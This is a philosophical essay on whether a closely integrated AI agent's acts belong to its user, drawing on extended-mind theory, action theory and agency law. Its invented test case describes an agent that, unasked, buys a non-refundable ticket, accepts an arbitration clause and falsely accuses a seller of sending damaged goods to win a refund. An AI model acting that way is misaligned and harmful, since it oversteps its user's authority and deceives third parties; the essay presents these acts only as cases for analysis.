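# Whose action is it when a tightly integrated AI agent acts for its user?

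## The question and four test cases

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks and acts on outside systems for someone. It can read and send mail, fill in forms, book travel and pay for things. The person it acts for is its user, and the company that builds or runs it is its provider. When an agent sends an email or buys a ticket using its user's accounts, in the user's style and without telling them, it is less clear whose act it was than if the user had done it by hand. Philosophers of mind and action have theories that bear on this question, and courts already have rules about people who act for others.

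Take an invented user, Dana. Her AI agent holds her mail, her calendar, her payment card and two years of her messages. She set it up with a broad instruction to take care of routine matters. In one week it does four things without asking her:

- It answers a colleague in her style and commits her to a deadline.
- It buys a $600 non-refundable plane ticket.
- It accepts a website's terms of use, including an arbitration clause, which is a promise to take any dispute to a private arbitrator and not to court.
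- It falsely accuses a seller of sending damaged goods, in order to win her a refund.

Dana asked for none of these in particular, and she finds out about each one afterwards.

Most of the technology for this is already on sale. In September 2026 OpenAI launched personal agents called dots. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps working while the user is away, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager, and a feature called Wallet lets users complete purchases inside ChatGPT. Dana's agent goes further than these products as OpenAI presents them, because Wallet needs the user's approval, and in an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* the dot starts a refund request only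 "once you approve".

Few people use such agents so far. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in a June 2026 survey of 7,675 US adults, 8% used agentic AI and 40% would hand at least one everyday task to it. The 40% figure is somewhat suspect because it counts anyone who picked a single task from a list, and the firm behind the survey sells companies help with how AI systems describe them. *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (The Next Web, 2026) relays OpenAI's own count of 10 million weekly users for its two agent products in July, before dots existed. Most Americans still say they would refuse Dana's arrangement. YouGov found in June that 28% would let AI answer their calls and messages without human oversight. In another YouGov survey, 56% would not let an AI shop for them at all, and a further 24% would insist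 on approving every transaction.

### The parts of a personal AI agent

An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. On its own, the model can only produce text, so the provider adds software that runs it repeatedly and passes its output to other programs.

One of the things around the model is memory, meaning stored notes and past messages that the software adds to the model's input when a task calls for them. Memory lets an agent write like Dana even though the same model serves a great many other people. The personal part can be quite small. In *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions that can act on outside services, interviewees typically kept their agent's persona and memories in the same files.

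The agent also has tools, which are programs that the model can call to search, send, book or pay. Tools determine what an agent can do, which *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 such tools, calls its "action space". An agent that can manage bank accounts can do much more harm than one that can only look up the weather. Credentials are the passwords, access keys and card details that let the tools work on Dana's accounts, because they lead outside systems to accept the agent's actions as coming from her.

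Suppose an email about a conference arrives. The model processes it, writes a plan, calls a search tool, gets a list of fares, picks one, fills in the airline's form and pays for the ticket with Dana's card. Her own instruction came at the start, perhaps months earlier. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats this distance as a security problem, since planning steps, retrieved documents, the output of other tools and details the model made up can all come between a request and the act. The airline receives only the last step, which uses Dana's login and card and may look to its systems exactly like a purchase she made herself.

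The provider keeps control of much of this. Users choose which apps to connect and set rules for what a dot may do alone, and a separate check runs before it acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). But OpenAI picks the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* notes that dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, less than a day after OpenAI had delayed the newer GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. A provider that picks the model can also replace it overnight. Dana would then have an agent with the same name, memory and card, but with different tendencies about when to buy and what to tell a seller.

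### Attribution, moral responsibility and liability

"Whose action is it?" combines three questions. Attribution is about whose act it was, before any question of blame or payment. Moral responsibility is about who can fittingly be praised or blamed for it. Liability is about who has a legal duty to answer for the act or its harm. In ordinary life the same person is usually the answer to all three, so people seldom need to tell them apart, but the answers sometimes differ.

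A person can do something without being to blame for the result. A host reads a label that wrongly lists no nuts and serves the cake to a guest with an allergy. Serving the cake was the host's act alone, but the host is not to blame for the guest's illness. A person can also be partly to blame for what someone else does. If a man hands his car keys to a friend who is plainly drunk, and the friend crashes, the friend did the driving, but the man is partly to blame for the crash because he handed over the keys. Liability can fall on someone who neither did the act nor did anything wrong. If a bakery's driver scrapes a parked car on the morning round, the owner is liable for the damage in many legal systems, even if she chose the driver with care and was asleep at the time.

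*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) traces the philosophical basis for separating law from morality here to Kant. Law deals with the outward form of what people do to one another, while morality deals with their inner motives. The actions of something that falls well short of being a moral agent can therefore still have legal consequences.

Dana's four cases don't all raise the same questions. Her colleague wants to know whether Dana made a promise, which is a matter of attribution. There may be no one worth blaming for the ticket, but $600 is gone and somebody has to bear the loss. The arbitration clause is also a matter of attribution, because it is hard to see how an agreement could keep Dana out of court if neither she nor anyone acting for her made it. The false accusation raises all the questions at once, and one could consistently answer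 that Dana did not lie about the seller, should be a little ashamed, and owes the seller money.

### "Agent" in computing, philosophy and law

Part of the confusion comes from the word "agent", which has a different meaning in each of the fields that use it.

Computing defines "agent" broadly. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) follows, counts as an agent anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer a profile of seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner ranks low on these capacities, but they see little reason to deny that it is an agent. Today's AI agents rank much higher, though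 people still set most of their final goals and the software is free to choose sub-goals and plans. This fits Dana's case fairly well, since she might well endorse the goal of getting her money back, but the software came up with the accusation as a means to it.

Philosophers usually require more for agency. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Facal (2026) summarises a May 2026 symposium of the Canadian research consortium IVADO. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued there that agency in the philosophical sense includes pursuing one's own ends, whereas AI agents get theirs from outside. Anandi Hattiangadi went further and denied that large language models have any beliefs, desires or intentions. Xabier Barandiaran called current AI intelligence without agency because, unlike living things, a language model does not keep itself going and no outcomes matter to it. Jeff Sebo thought agency should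 not be treated as a yes-or-no question. He distinguished minimal agency (goal-directed, adaptive behaviour) from intentional agency, which adds beliefs and desires, and from rational agency, which adds the capacity to reflect on and revise them. He warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than humans, whose goals also owe much to biology and upbringing.

Sebo's approach is more useful for Dana because her four cases do not all require the same kind of agency. Minimal agency is enough to buy a ticket, but lying requires believing that a statement is false and intending to deceive someone with it. If Hattiangadi is right, the software cannot have lied to the marketplace. If Dana did not lie either, then a false accusation harmed the seller even though nobody lied.

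A legal agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, as an estate agent acts for the owner of a house. This is a role, and it does not depend on how clever or self-directed the agent is. "Legal agency" can also have a broader meaning, which Fourie uses, of a legal person's ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. Children have legal rights but generally cannot make contracts as adults can, so they are legal persons without the full power to act in law. Fourie classes as controversial the question of whether software could ever have that power in its own right. A company that sells Dana a product called an "agent" has not thereby given her a legal agent. The EU's AI Act does not define "agent", as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out, and covers this software simply as an "AI system".

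### Four models of the same software

OpenAI described its dots in two incompatible ways on the day it launched them. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* quotes Altman, the company's chief executive, telling developers that they could delegate work as they would to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff". A heading in OpenAI's *Introducing dots* reads "Dots are an extension of you". The two descriptions conflict because a chief of staff is a separate person from Dana, not an extension of Dana. The same split appears in the research literature, not only in marketing, and the literature also contains two other competing views.

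The oldest of them treats an AI agent as a tool, like a mail filter or a spreadsheet formula but more powerful. *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026) defends this view in an exchange with the information scientist Chirag Shah, arguing that any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)" and that the word "agent" causes misconceptions. Shah agreed that this is correct about what the systems are, but replied that it may understate the practical stakes, because people deploy them as if they had agency. Under the tool model, either Dana did a given act with her equipment or her equipment malfunctioned. The email to her colleague fits the first description fairly well. The accusation fits neither, because Dana did not use the software to deceive anyone, and the software was working normally when it pursued a refund, which is the sort of thing she has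 it for.

On the opposite view, the AI agent is a separate actor. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that agents have crossed over from property to participant, "an *actor* in society with certain skills". Some users of AI companions seem to feel this too. *A Life of Its Own* describes companions that people set up to write to them first, or to decline a request. If Dana's agent is an actor of this kind, all four acts are the software's, though she may deserve blame for letting it act, like the man with the car keys. But the software has no money and cannot be sued, so the airline and the seller will turn to Dana or the provider whichever theory is right. *Behind the Paper*, a short essay on human–AI co-agency, finds both the tool view and the autonomous-actor view incomplete, because human decisions, technical design and institutions enable and limit whatever initiative an AI system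 appears to have. That is a fair account of how the ticket came about, but it does not settle whom the airline should charge.

Altman's chief of staff belongs to the representative model, in which the AI agent acts in Dana's place and its acts count as hers as long as they stay within what she permitted. *Delegation Rights* (2026) calls agents "account-level proxies", which gain no right of their own to enter a platform and only exercise the account holder's. Although *The AI Criminal Mastermind* refers to an actor, it also comes close to this position, since it compares the user's relation to an AI agent with a client's relation to a real estate agent. Whether an act counts as Dana's then depends on the scope of her permission, which lawyers call authority. An instruction to take care of routine matters plausibly covers a reply about a deadline. Whether it covers $600 or an arbitration clause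 is open to argument, and it hardly covers a false accusation. The model has the advantage that it can treat the four acts differently. The objection is that a human chief of staff can understand an instruction, refuse it, and answer personally for going beyond it, and it is far from obvious that software can.

The remaining idea is that the AI agent is part of Dana herself. It draws on extended cognition, the thesis that things outside the body can be parts of a person's mental processes and not only aids to them. *Is it Me?* (2026) applies this thesis to AI systems that become "part and parcel" of how a user reasons and even speaks, and presents a virtual-reality prototype in which an AI system alters the voice and words of the avatar a person inhabits. The Japanese version of the launch announcement, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), has a stronger heading than the English one, calling the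 dot the user's *bunshin*, a second self. Its text promises work that looks as if the user had finished it, delivered before the user thinks of asking. The model becomes more plausible with integration, which depends on how constantly available and trusted the agent is, how well it fits its user and how much memory the two share. Dana's agent does well on all these counts. If the model is right, she made the promise, bought the ticket, accepted the terms and accused the seller, just as if she had typed every word, and "my agent did it" is no better an excuse than "my hand did it". She would also have made a false accusation before she knew of it. Anyone who defends the model must either accept that result or explain how the software can be part of Dana's mind without everything it does being her action.

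## When a device counts as part of a person's mind

The idea that software could be part of Dana rests on work by Clark and Chalmers (1998). In *The extended mind*, they argued that some of a person's thinking goes on outside the skull, and that a notebook can hold some of a person's beliefs.

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. A player can rotate a shape mentally or press a button that rotates it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that mental rotation takes about 1,000 milliseconds and using the button takes about 300, including the time to select it. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. The implant's work seems to be as much a part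 of thinking as ordinary mental rotation. But the button does the same job as the implant, and the obvious difference is that the button is outside the head.

Clark and Chalmers draw a general rule from this, now known as the parity principle. If something outside the head does a job that people would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head, then it is part of the thinking. The principle only rules out location as a reason to exclude something, so a thing can be useful to a thinker without being part of the thinking.

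### Otto and Inga

Showing that beliefs can extend beyond the brain takes a further argument, because a person could do some processing on a screen and still keep every belief in the brain. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere to record what he learns and look up what he needs. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in his notebook, and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, since people aren't thinking about most of their beliefs at any given moment. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

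Clark and Chalmers reject the reply that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address, and learned the address by reading it. They call this "one step too many". Nobody explains Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory, and explaining nearly everything Otto does would require the extra step. They also describe a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and the natural explanation is that he believes the museum is there. If so, he and Otto have different beliefs even though their brains are identical.

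Four features make Otto's notebook a good case:

- **Reliance.** Otto rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
- **Availability.** He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement.** He accepts what he finds there as soon as he finds it.
- **Past endorsement.** He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

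Clark and Chalmers call it "arguable" whether past endorsement is necessary, because people may acquire some beliefs without consciously accepting them, for instance through subliminal perception. They treat the other three criteria as crucial. They set no exact threshold and allow that some borderline cases may have no definite answer.

They also allow that another person can play the notebook's role. A waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite meals, and a secretary or an accountant might hold others. This complicates the contrast between a chief of staff and an extension of Dana, because on this view a chief of staff could hold some of Dana's beliefs. That would not make all of the chief of staff's thoughts Dana's. Whether a piece of information counts as part of her mind depends on the role it plays for her, and the same should hold for software.

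### Integration as a matter of degree

The parity principle plays down the differences between notebooks and brains, which Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, regards as a drawback. Memories in the brain blend with one another and change as new information comes in, while a notebook entry stays the same, which is often why people write things down. Heersmink follows John Sutton in starting from complementarity, the idea that outside resources can be part of thinking because they do what brains do badly.

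He proposes eight dimensions for measuring how closely a person and a device fit together. Information can flow one way, as from a road sign to a driver, or back and forth, as when each new paragraph of an essay prompts the writer to change the outline. Access can be more or less reliable, and the relationship more or less durable. People can trust the information to different degrees, use the device with or without conscious effort (procedural transparency), and find its contents easy or hard to interpret (informational transparency). They can also tailor the device to themselves (individualization). Finally, using it can transform them, as doing sums on paper eventually changes what people can do in their heads.

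A person and device that score high on all eight dimensions are an obvious case of an extended mind, while a pair that scores low on all of them is just a person with a handy object. Heersmink sets no threshold for the many cases in between and declines to rank the dimensions. This is realistic, but it means the scheme can show that Dana's agent is closely integrated with her without settling whether it is part of her mind. A pair can also score high on one dimension and low on another. Two years of messages have made Dana's agent highly individualized, yet when it bought the plane ticket, it sent her nothing until after the purchase.

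### Objections to extended cognition

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think the whole argument rests on confusing being closely connected to a thinker (coupling) with being part of the thinking (constitution). In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, they imagine someone asking why a pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and being told that it was coupled to a mathematician. That connection doesn't make the pencil part of the thinking, just as a greenhouse isn't part of a tomato plant that may die without it.

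Adams and Aizawa's position is more modest than the joke suggests. In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they accepted that thinking could extend beyond the body and held only that nobody had shown an actual case. They also did not believe that the concept of cognition requires a brain. They compared that question to asking whether the concept of a penguin requires penguins to live in the Antarctic.

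Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that a pencil doesn't think, but neither does a single neuron, and that what matters is whether a part plays the right role in a larger system that does. This answers the pencil objection but concedes that coupling is not enough, so a defender of extended cognition has to say what the right role is. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred) and Maher deny that Clark and Chalmers commit the fallacy, but they require the coupled system as a whole to take responsibility for its "semantic activity", which means roughly that it must answer for what it represents as true. Dana and her agent would struggle to meet this requirement, because she had the undamaged goods while the agent was reporting them damaged, and nothing in the supposed system resolved the conflict.

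Robert Rupert's rival account of the same facts is called the embedded view. As Clowes, Smart and Heersmink describe it in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (2024), notebooks and phones influence thinking, sometimes a great deal, but the thinking itself stays inside the body. The two sides can agree about everything Otto does and still disagree, according to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, about whether some of what people used to call the environment is literally part of a mind. The best argument against Rupert is still that his account adds a pointless step to the explanation of what Otto does. That argument is only as strong as the person's habit of using the device. Otto consults his notebook constantly and without a second thought. But if someone checks a train timetable once a month, it is not pointlessly complex to say that she believed the times were on the website and then read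 them.

Kim Sterelny treats the extended mind as an extreme case of something far more common, the use of supports for thinking such as maps and dictionaries, which he calls scaffolding. Many people share most of this scaffolding. Heersmink reports that Sterelny sorts it by how far people trust it, how far they have tailored it, and whether one person or many use it. Most of the books in Sterelny's professional library are interchangeable with other copies, but some contain underlining and comments that make sense mainly to him. Entrenchment goes further than this, because the owner and the object have each adapted to the other, as Otto and his notebook have. Dana's agent is probably close to entrenched, since it has adapted to her and, if she no longer keeps track of her own appointments, she has also adapted to it.

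Another worry is that if a notebook can be part of a person's mind, a library or the whole Internet might be too. Clark and Chalmers relied on their conditions to prevent this. In 1998 they expected the Internet to fail several of them for all but unusually trusting and skilful users, but that defence is weaker now that so many people have the Internet on their phones. Clowes and colleagues discuss DBpedia, a machine-readable version of Wikipedia, and allow that such a shared resource could be part of many minds at once. Requiring past endorsement would exclude most of it, because nobody has consciously accepted all of Wikipedia, but Clark and Chalmers were least sure about this condition. Dropping it so that AI can count as part of a mind would also allow many other resources to count.

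### Extending minds with generative AI

Clark expects the thesis to apply to AI. In an interview quoted by Stephen Downes, he predicts that people will "routinely extend [their] minds using various forms of more personalized A.I." He says this requires the outside information to be properly integrated with what the brain already knows. New Scientist reports that he doesn't consider extending the mind this way good or bad in itself, but worries that people will come to depend on services that may become unavailable.

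Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, makes the broader claim that language models are neither thinkers like people nor mere instruments, and that they can become part of how people make sense of the world once they enter everyday practices. This claim concerns a whole way of life, whereas Clark and Chalmers asked about one person's access to one store of information, so it helps less in deciding what belongs to Dana's mind. In 2019, José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced a narrower term, AI-extender, for an AI device that performs part of its user's thinking and has no aims or initiative of its own.

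Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) report the most detailed test in *ChatGPT, extended*, which asks whether a language model, rather than a person, can have an extended memory. They split 58 of Clark's publications, almost a million words, into passages and stored them in a database. When someone asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and sends them to a GPT model with the question. The resulting system, Digital Andy, looks rather like Otto, with a neural network in place of the brain and a database in place of the notebook.

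They tried it on 20 questions about Clark's work in December 2023, using a model that is now very old. Without the passages, the model didn't recognise "wideware", a term of Clark's. But when they told it to answer as Clark would, still without the passages, it got that question and several others right, so it must have picked up some of Clark's philosophy in training. Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem, because the passages partly repeat what the model had already learned, whereas Otto presumably has no second copy of the address in his head. They don't think the problem is fatal, because if Inga started using a notebook for addresses that she also remembered, the notebook could still guide her, as long as she actually used what she found in it.

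The co-authors said no because of the agency problem. Otto looks things up himself because he wants to go to the museum, whereas Digital Andy's app does the searching and gives it the result. One could just as well call the model a part of the app. The co-authors disagree about how much this matters, and they note that the problem goes away for newer models that decide when to search.

Dana's agent is a model of that newer kind. On this reasoning, her mailbox might well be part of the agent's extended memory, but that is no evidence that the agent is part of hers.

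### Dana's agent and the four conditions

Suppose Dana never makes plans without asking the agent what is in her calendar. She then relies on the agent for appointments as much as Otto relies on his notebook. But reliance is about what a person consults before acting, and Dana consulted nothing in the four test cases. The stored information guided what the software did that week without guiding Dana the way a belief of hers would.

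Availability is similar. Dana can reach her mail and calendar through the agent at any hour if she has a charged phone and a connection. Otto can't read his notebook in the dark either, but Clark and Chalmers accept such gaps as long as the information is usually there when he needs it. The agent's plans are harder to access, since Dana would have had to ask at the right moment to learn that it was about to buy a ticket, and she had no reason to.

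She presumably accepts what the agent tells her about her calendar without checking, which is automatic endorsement. She probably wouldn't accept all four results of the week in the same way. She might feel that she could have written the email to her colleague, but the accusation would probably horrify her. An outsider can't easily tell these cases apart, because the agent imitates her style and both messages sound like things she would stand by.

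Much of the stored material even meets the condition of past endorsement, because Dana wrote those messages herself. But she had never accepted anything about a $600 fare or damaged goods. Endorsing information means accepting that it is true, so she didn't endorse these claims in advance by telling the agent to take care of routine matters. She couldn't have accepted that the goods were damaged before the software made that up.

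The agent therefore meets the criteria only in part. A store of Dana's own messages and appointments, which she consults all the time and trusts, is about as good a candidate for being part of her mind as Otto's notebook is for his. The model that composes new plans and emails from that store is a much weaker candidate. One could qualify without the other, even though a provider sells them as one product.

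A defender could cite Otto's twin, who has a false belief because his notebook contains a mistake, and argue that Dana may likewise have falsely believed that the seller had sent damaged goods. But the twin wrote the wrong address himself and acted on it. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe an entry if someone had tampered with his notebook. The accusation is closer to that case, except that the agent, which plays the notebook's role here, added the entry itself.

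### How the agent differs from a notebook

Unlike a notebook, a language model is opaque, because users can't see why it produced one sentence rather than another. This difference matters less than it seems to, because brains are opaque too. Inga doesn't know how she retrieves an address. Heersmink's two kinds of transparency concern how easily a person can use a device and understand what it presents, and a device can do well on both even if its user doesn't know how it works inside. Clowes and colleagues describe a recruiter who assesses candidates with opaque software, and they stipulate that the software meets the conditions for being part of her mind even though it turns out to be biased. Opacity does make errors harder to catch, which gives Dana a reason to check what the agent produces. The more she checks, the less she endorses automatically, so the agent is less a part of a careful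 user's mind than of a careless user's.

A bigger difference is that outsiders can control the device. Heersmink recalls an Australian television advertisement in which a parent shops from a list on a phone while a child at home adds things to it. Clowes and colleagues imagine Otto's notebook stored online, where companies, hackers or governments might access it. Clark and Chalmers's answer to such cases is that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, but the mere possibility doesn't take away her beliefs. For Dana, though, interference is more than a possibility, because providers routinely replace models. If the model is part of her mind, a company can alter part of her mind without her noticing.

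The provider also has its own interests. Noller reports several critics who think that writers on extended cognition have been too optimistic about this. Haraldsen argues that older aids to thought, such as the art of memory, served their users' goals, while many digital systems advance corporate interests that differ from or even oppose those goals. Slaby uses the term "mind invasion" for the way technologies and institutions shape people's feelings and habits from outside. Aagaard points out that devices can draw people into acting against their better judgment. But the four conditions don't exclude a device for serving someone else. Bad habits are part of a person's mind too, including those that began with advertising. If Dana's agent chose more expensive flights because its provider earned a commission, she would have good reason to trust it less, but this would not show that the agent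 was outside her mind as long as she went on trusting it.

The hardest difference to accommodate is that the agent produces new content. Novelty alone doesn't stop a device from counting as part of a person's mind, since a pocket calculator also gives answers its user has never seen, and Clark and Chalmers count rotating a Tetris shape on a screen as thinking. But it does make the agent more like the Tetris example than like Otto's stored beliefs. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins the word "midtended" for this kind of case, which it places between intention and extension, with drawing and writing as the main examples. Unlike a notebook, which gives back thoughts its owner has already had, a generative system can contribute while the person is still working out what to say.

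When Dana drafts an email with the agent, keeping one phrase and rejecting another, information goes back and forth as it does between a writer and a page. There is a decent case for calling that extended thinking. In the four test cases, however, the software planned, searched and wrote, and nothing came back to Dana until it had finished. Smart and colleagues observe that in the standard examples, a person starts a process that then affects that person. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes a similar principle from Clark, that even when thinking extends into the surroundings, the organism remains "the core and currently the most active element". In the refund case, the software was the most active element, and Dana's brain contributed nothing between her general instruction and the finished accusation.

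## Whether an extended mind makes for extended action

If the AI agent is part of Dana's mind, it may seem obvious that she bought the plane ticket. Getting to that conclusion takes several steps, though, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Enough integration makes a device part of a person's cognitive system, meaning everything that together does the person's thinking.
2. Some AI agents have that much integration with their users.
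3. What a person's cognitive system does is that person's action.
4. So what these AI agents do is their users' action.

Clark and Chalmers argued for something close to premise 1, and premise 2 is a claim about today's products. People rarely state premise 3, although the argument needs it to move from a claim about thinking to a claim about acting.

### The two premises about minds

Anyone who holds the embedded view, on which devices only influence thinking, will reject premise 1. That would defeat the argument, but it wouldn't show that Dana did none of the four things. People who sign contracts with pens are still the ones who sign, even though nobody regards the pens as part of their minds.

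Recent writing is divided over premise 2. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) suggests that a system someone keeps using to work through ideas may, under some conditions, take part in that person's thinking, whether or not it understands anything. By contrast, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people who use a language model well don't accept its output automatically, so the model is "consulted, not extended". It describes automatic acceptance as the main way teams of people and AI go wrong.

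Dana's agent only partly meets Clark and Chalmers's conditions for being part of her mind, and the model that chose the ticket is a weaker candidate than her stored messages. But we can suppose, for the sake of argument, that the whole agent, including the model, is as much a part of her mind as anything in her head.

### Brain processes that are not actions

Even then, the parity principle only requires us to treat the agent as we would a process in Dana's brain, and brains do many things that are not clearly anyone's actions. A sleepwalker's brain steers him around the furniture and out the front door, but most people would hesitate to say he decided to go out. A new mother at the top of the stairs may have a sudden, vivid thought of dropping her baby. The thought occurs in her own mind, but it horrifies her, and she has not planned or done anything.

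Tics are a mixed case, since many people with Tourette syndrome feel an urge beforehand and can hold a tic back for a while. For a minority, the tics include obscenities or insults. The speaker's own brain and voice produce the words, but a listener who knows about the condition doesn't conclude that he meant to insult her. The false accusation against the seller is rather similar. It came from Dana's account and sounded like her, but she would have rejected its content.

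Premise 3 is therefore false as it stands. The defender's best reply is that automatic processes often produce actions. Someone who drives home along a familiar road while thinking about dinner has driven home, and someone who types "kind regards" without deciding to has typed it. Perhaps Dana's agent is more like a habit than a tic. The email to her colleague fits this comparison fairly well, especially if she nearly always agrees to the deadlines that colleagues suggest. But the absent-minded driver will brake if a child runs into the road, whereas Dana couldn't interrupt a purchase she didn't know about.

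The defender could restrict premise 3 to processes that the person can steer or stop, or whose results she endorses. The restricted premise is much more plausible, but then control or endorsement decides whose action it is. Whether the process is part of the person's mind matters little, because Dana could also steer and stop things outside her mind, such as an oven timer.

### Tomczyk's case against the extended agent

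Tomczyk (2023) accepts that thinking can extend into devices but denies that a person and a device can together be one autonomous agent, meaning one that acts on its own decisions. On this view, an agent has to experience itself as the source of its actions. Tomczyk takes two reasons for this from the philosopher Tim Bayne. Without a feeling of forming and tracking a plan, a system couldn't choose freely between alternatives. It also wouldn't know what it was trying to do, so it couldn't reflect on whether it had chosen sensibly or succeeded.

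This experience requires consciousness, and Tomczyk argues that consciousness doesn't extend. The argument comes from Chalmers, who co-wrote *The extended mind*. He holds that people are conscious only of information that is directly available for controlling their behaviour as a whole. Information in a notebook has to travel from the page to the eye, then to the visual cortex, and then to the parts of the brain that control behaviour. Information already in the brain has to travel at most part of the last stage. Otto's belief about the museum can still extend to the notebook, because people can hold beliefs without being conscious of them. So the notebook may be part of his memory, but Otto alone remembers and decides.

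Tomczyk also discusses a case in which Otto commits a crime and can remember it only by reading his notebook. If the notebook helps make him who he is, then Otto-plus-notebook committed the crime, and it seems a court could punish only the pair. Tomczyk finds this hard to accept, but rightly adds that such awkward consequences are only a reason to look for an argument against extended agents, not an argument in themselves.

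Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza defend the extended agent on moral grounds. They argue that a device looks like a threat to a person's autonomy as long as it counts as something outside her, but that it can't threaten her from outside if it is part of her. They also argue that it would be unjust to hold someone fully responsible for failing at a task after suddenly losing the device she always used for it. Tomczyk agrees that this would be unjust. But Farina and Lavazza also require the person to consciously decide to make the device part of herself, and Tomczyk replies that only a human being can make that decision.

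The appeal to consciousness is the most vulnerable part of Tomczyk's argument. Chalmers's account of consciousness is contested, and the absent-minded driver shows that a feeling of being the source is a poor test for single actions, though Tomczyk needs that feeling only as a test for being an agent at all. More basically, the conclusion doesn't settle Dana's cases. If Dana alone is the agent, she might still act through processes that extend beyond her, just as Otto remembers with a notebook. Whether the act is hers would then depend on whether she decided on it.

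One of Tomczyk's examples shows how a person can get exactly what she intended without having done it. The MAIA project worked on wheelchairs that users steer with brain signals. In the example, a user intends to move forward, but an error hands control to the device, which happens to move the chair forward. Tomczyk denies that the user moved it, citing Myles Brand's rule that an intention must cause an action directly, leaving no room for anything else to take over. By this rule, the purchase might not have been Dana's act even if she had meant to buy that very ticket. But the rule seems too strict for acts done through software. If Dana writes an email at midnight and schedules it for eight in the morning, she has surely sent it, although she is asleep when it goes.

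Tomczyk sets aside devices that have intentions of their own, and expects that when a person works with one, the same questions arise as for a group. Whether Dana's agent is such a device depends partly on how much weight we give its planning.

### Devices that create or weaken moral agency

In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) also separate thinking from acting, but without relying on consciousness. They argue that a theory of what makes up a thinking process doesn't settle what makes up an agent, because agency depends on whether someone is in control or is being manipulated. A person's agency can depend on a device whether the device is part of her thinking or only influences it.

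Their first example is Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who gets anxiety attacks in which his head feels "full of ants", and who sometimes bullies his teammates to relieve them. His coach praises him when he stays calm and blames his outbursts on the condition, not on him. Then Ilari gets a smartwatch that detects an attack coming on, buzzes, and reminds him how to calm down, and his behaviour improves a great deal. It is hard to say whether he now deserves less credit, since self-control takes less effort, or the same credit, since his intentions were good all along. The example is realistic, as a 2010 project designed a wristband and heart-rate belt for children with ADHD that work in much the same way.

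Telakivi and colleagues then set out three conditions, adapted from Kenneth Himma, that a moral agent must meet:

- She can make free choices.
- She can deliberate about what she ought to do in the light of moral reasons.
- She has the motivation and the ability to act on that deliberation.

They imagine people who meet a condition for responsibility only with a device's help. Mari has borderline personality disorder so severe that she can't choose freely when her emotions run high, until she wears a shirt that improves her impulse control. Riku can't tell when he has upset someone, so he can't deliberate about it without a helmet that recognises emotions. Lisa is depressed and knows what she ought to do but can't bring herself to start. Her device monitors her moods and releases chemicals that raise her motivation. In each case, the device makes the person responsible for behaviour they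 couldn't have answered for before.

A device can also undermine one of the conditions for moral agency in someone who is already a moral agent. Reko gets an AI assistant to plan his days, suggest replies to friends and tell him what to drop when he is too busy. After a while, his choices come from the assistant and he no longer feels in charge of them. Jari's memory enhancer sometimes supplies vivid memories of things that never happened, and he starts to base moral decisions on them. Sari buys a device that tells her the right thing to do, and gradually stops caring about doing it.

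People tend to see Mari and her shirt as forming a moral agent together, but Reko as a moral agent whose assistant gets in his way. Yet the two pairs could be much alike as thinking systems. Telakivi and colleagues suggest starting from the capacities that make someone a moral agent and counting whatever supplies them as part of the agent. The shirt would then be part of Mari, but the assistant wouldn't be part of Reko.

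Under this rule, a device belongs to the person only when it does her good. That can look convenient, but people already treat brains the same way. Ilari's coach doesn't hold his outbursts against him, even though they come from his own brain. This is further evidence against premise 3, and it suggests that judgements about agency never closely followed the boundaries of the thinking system.

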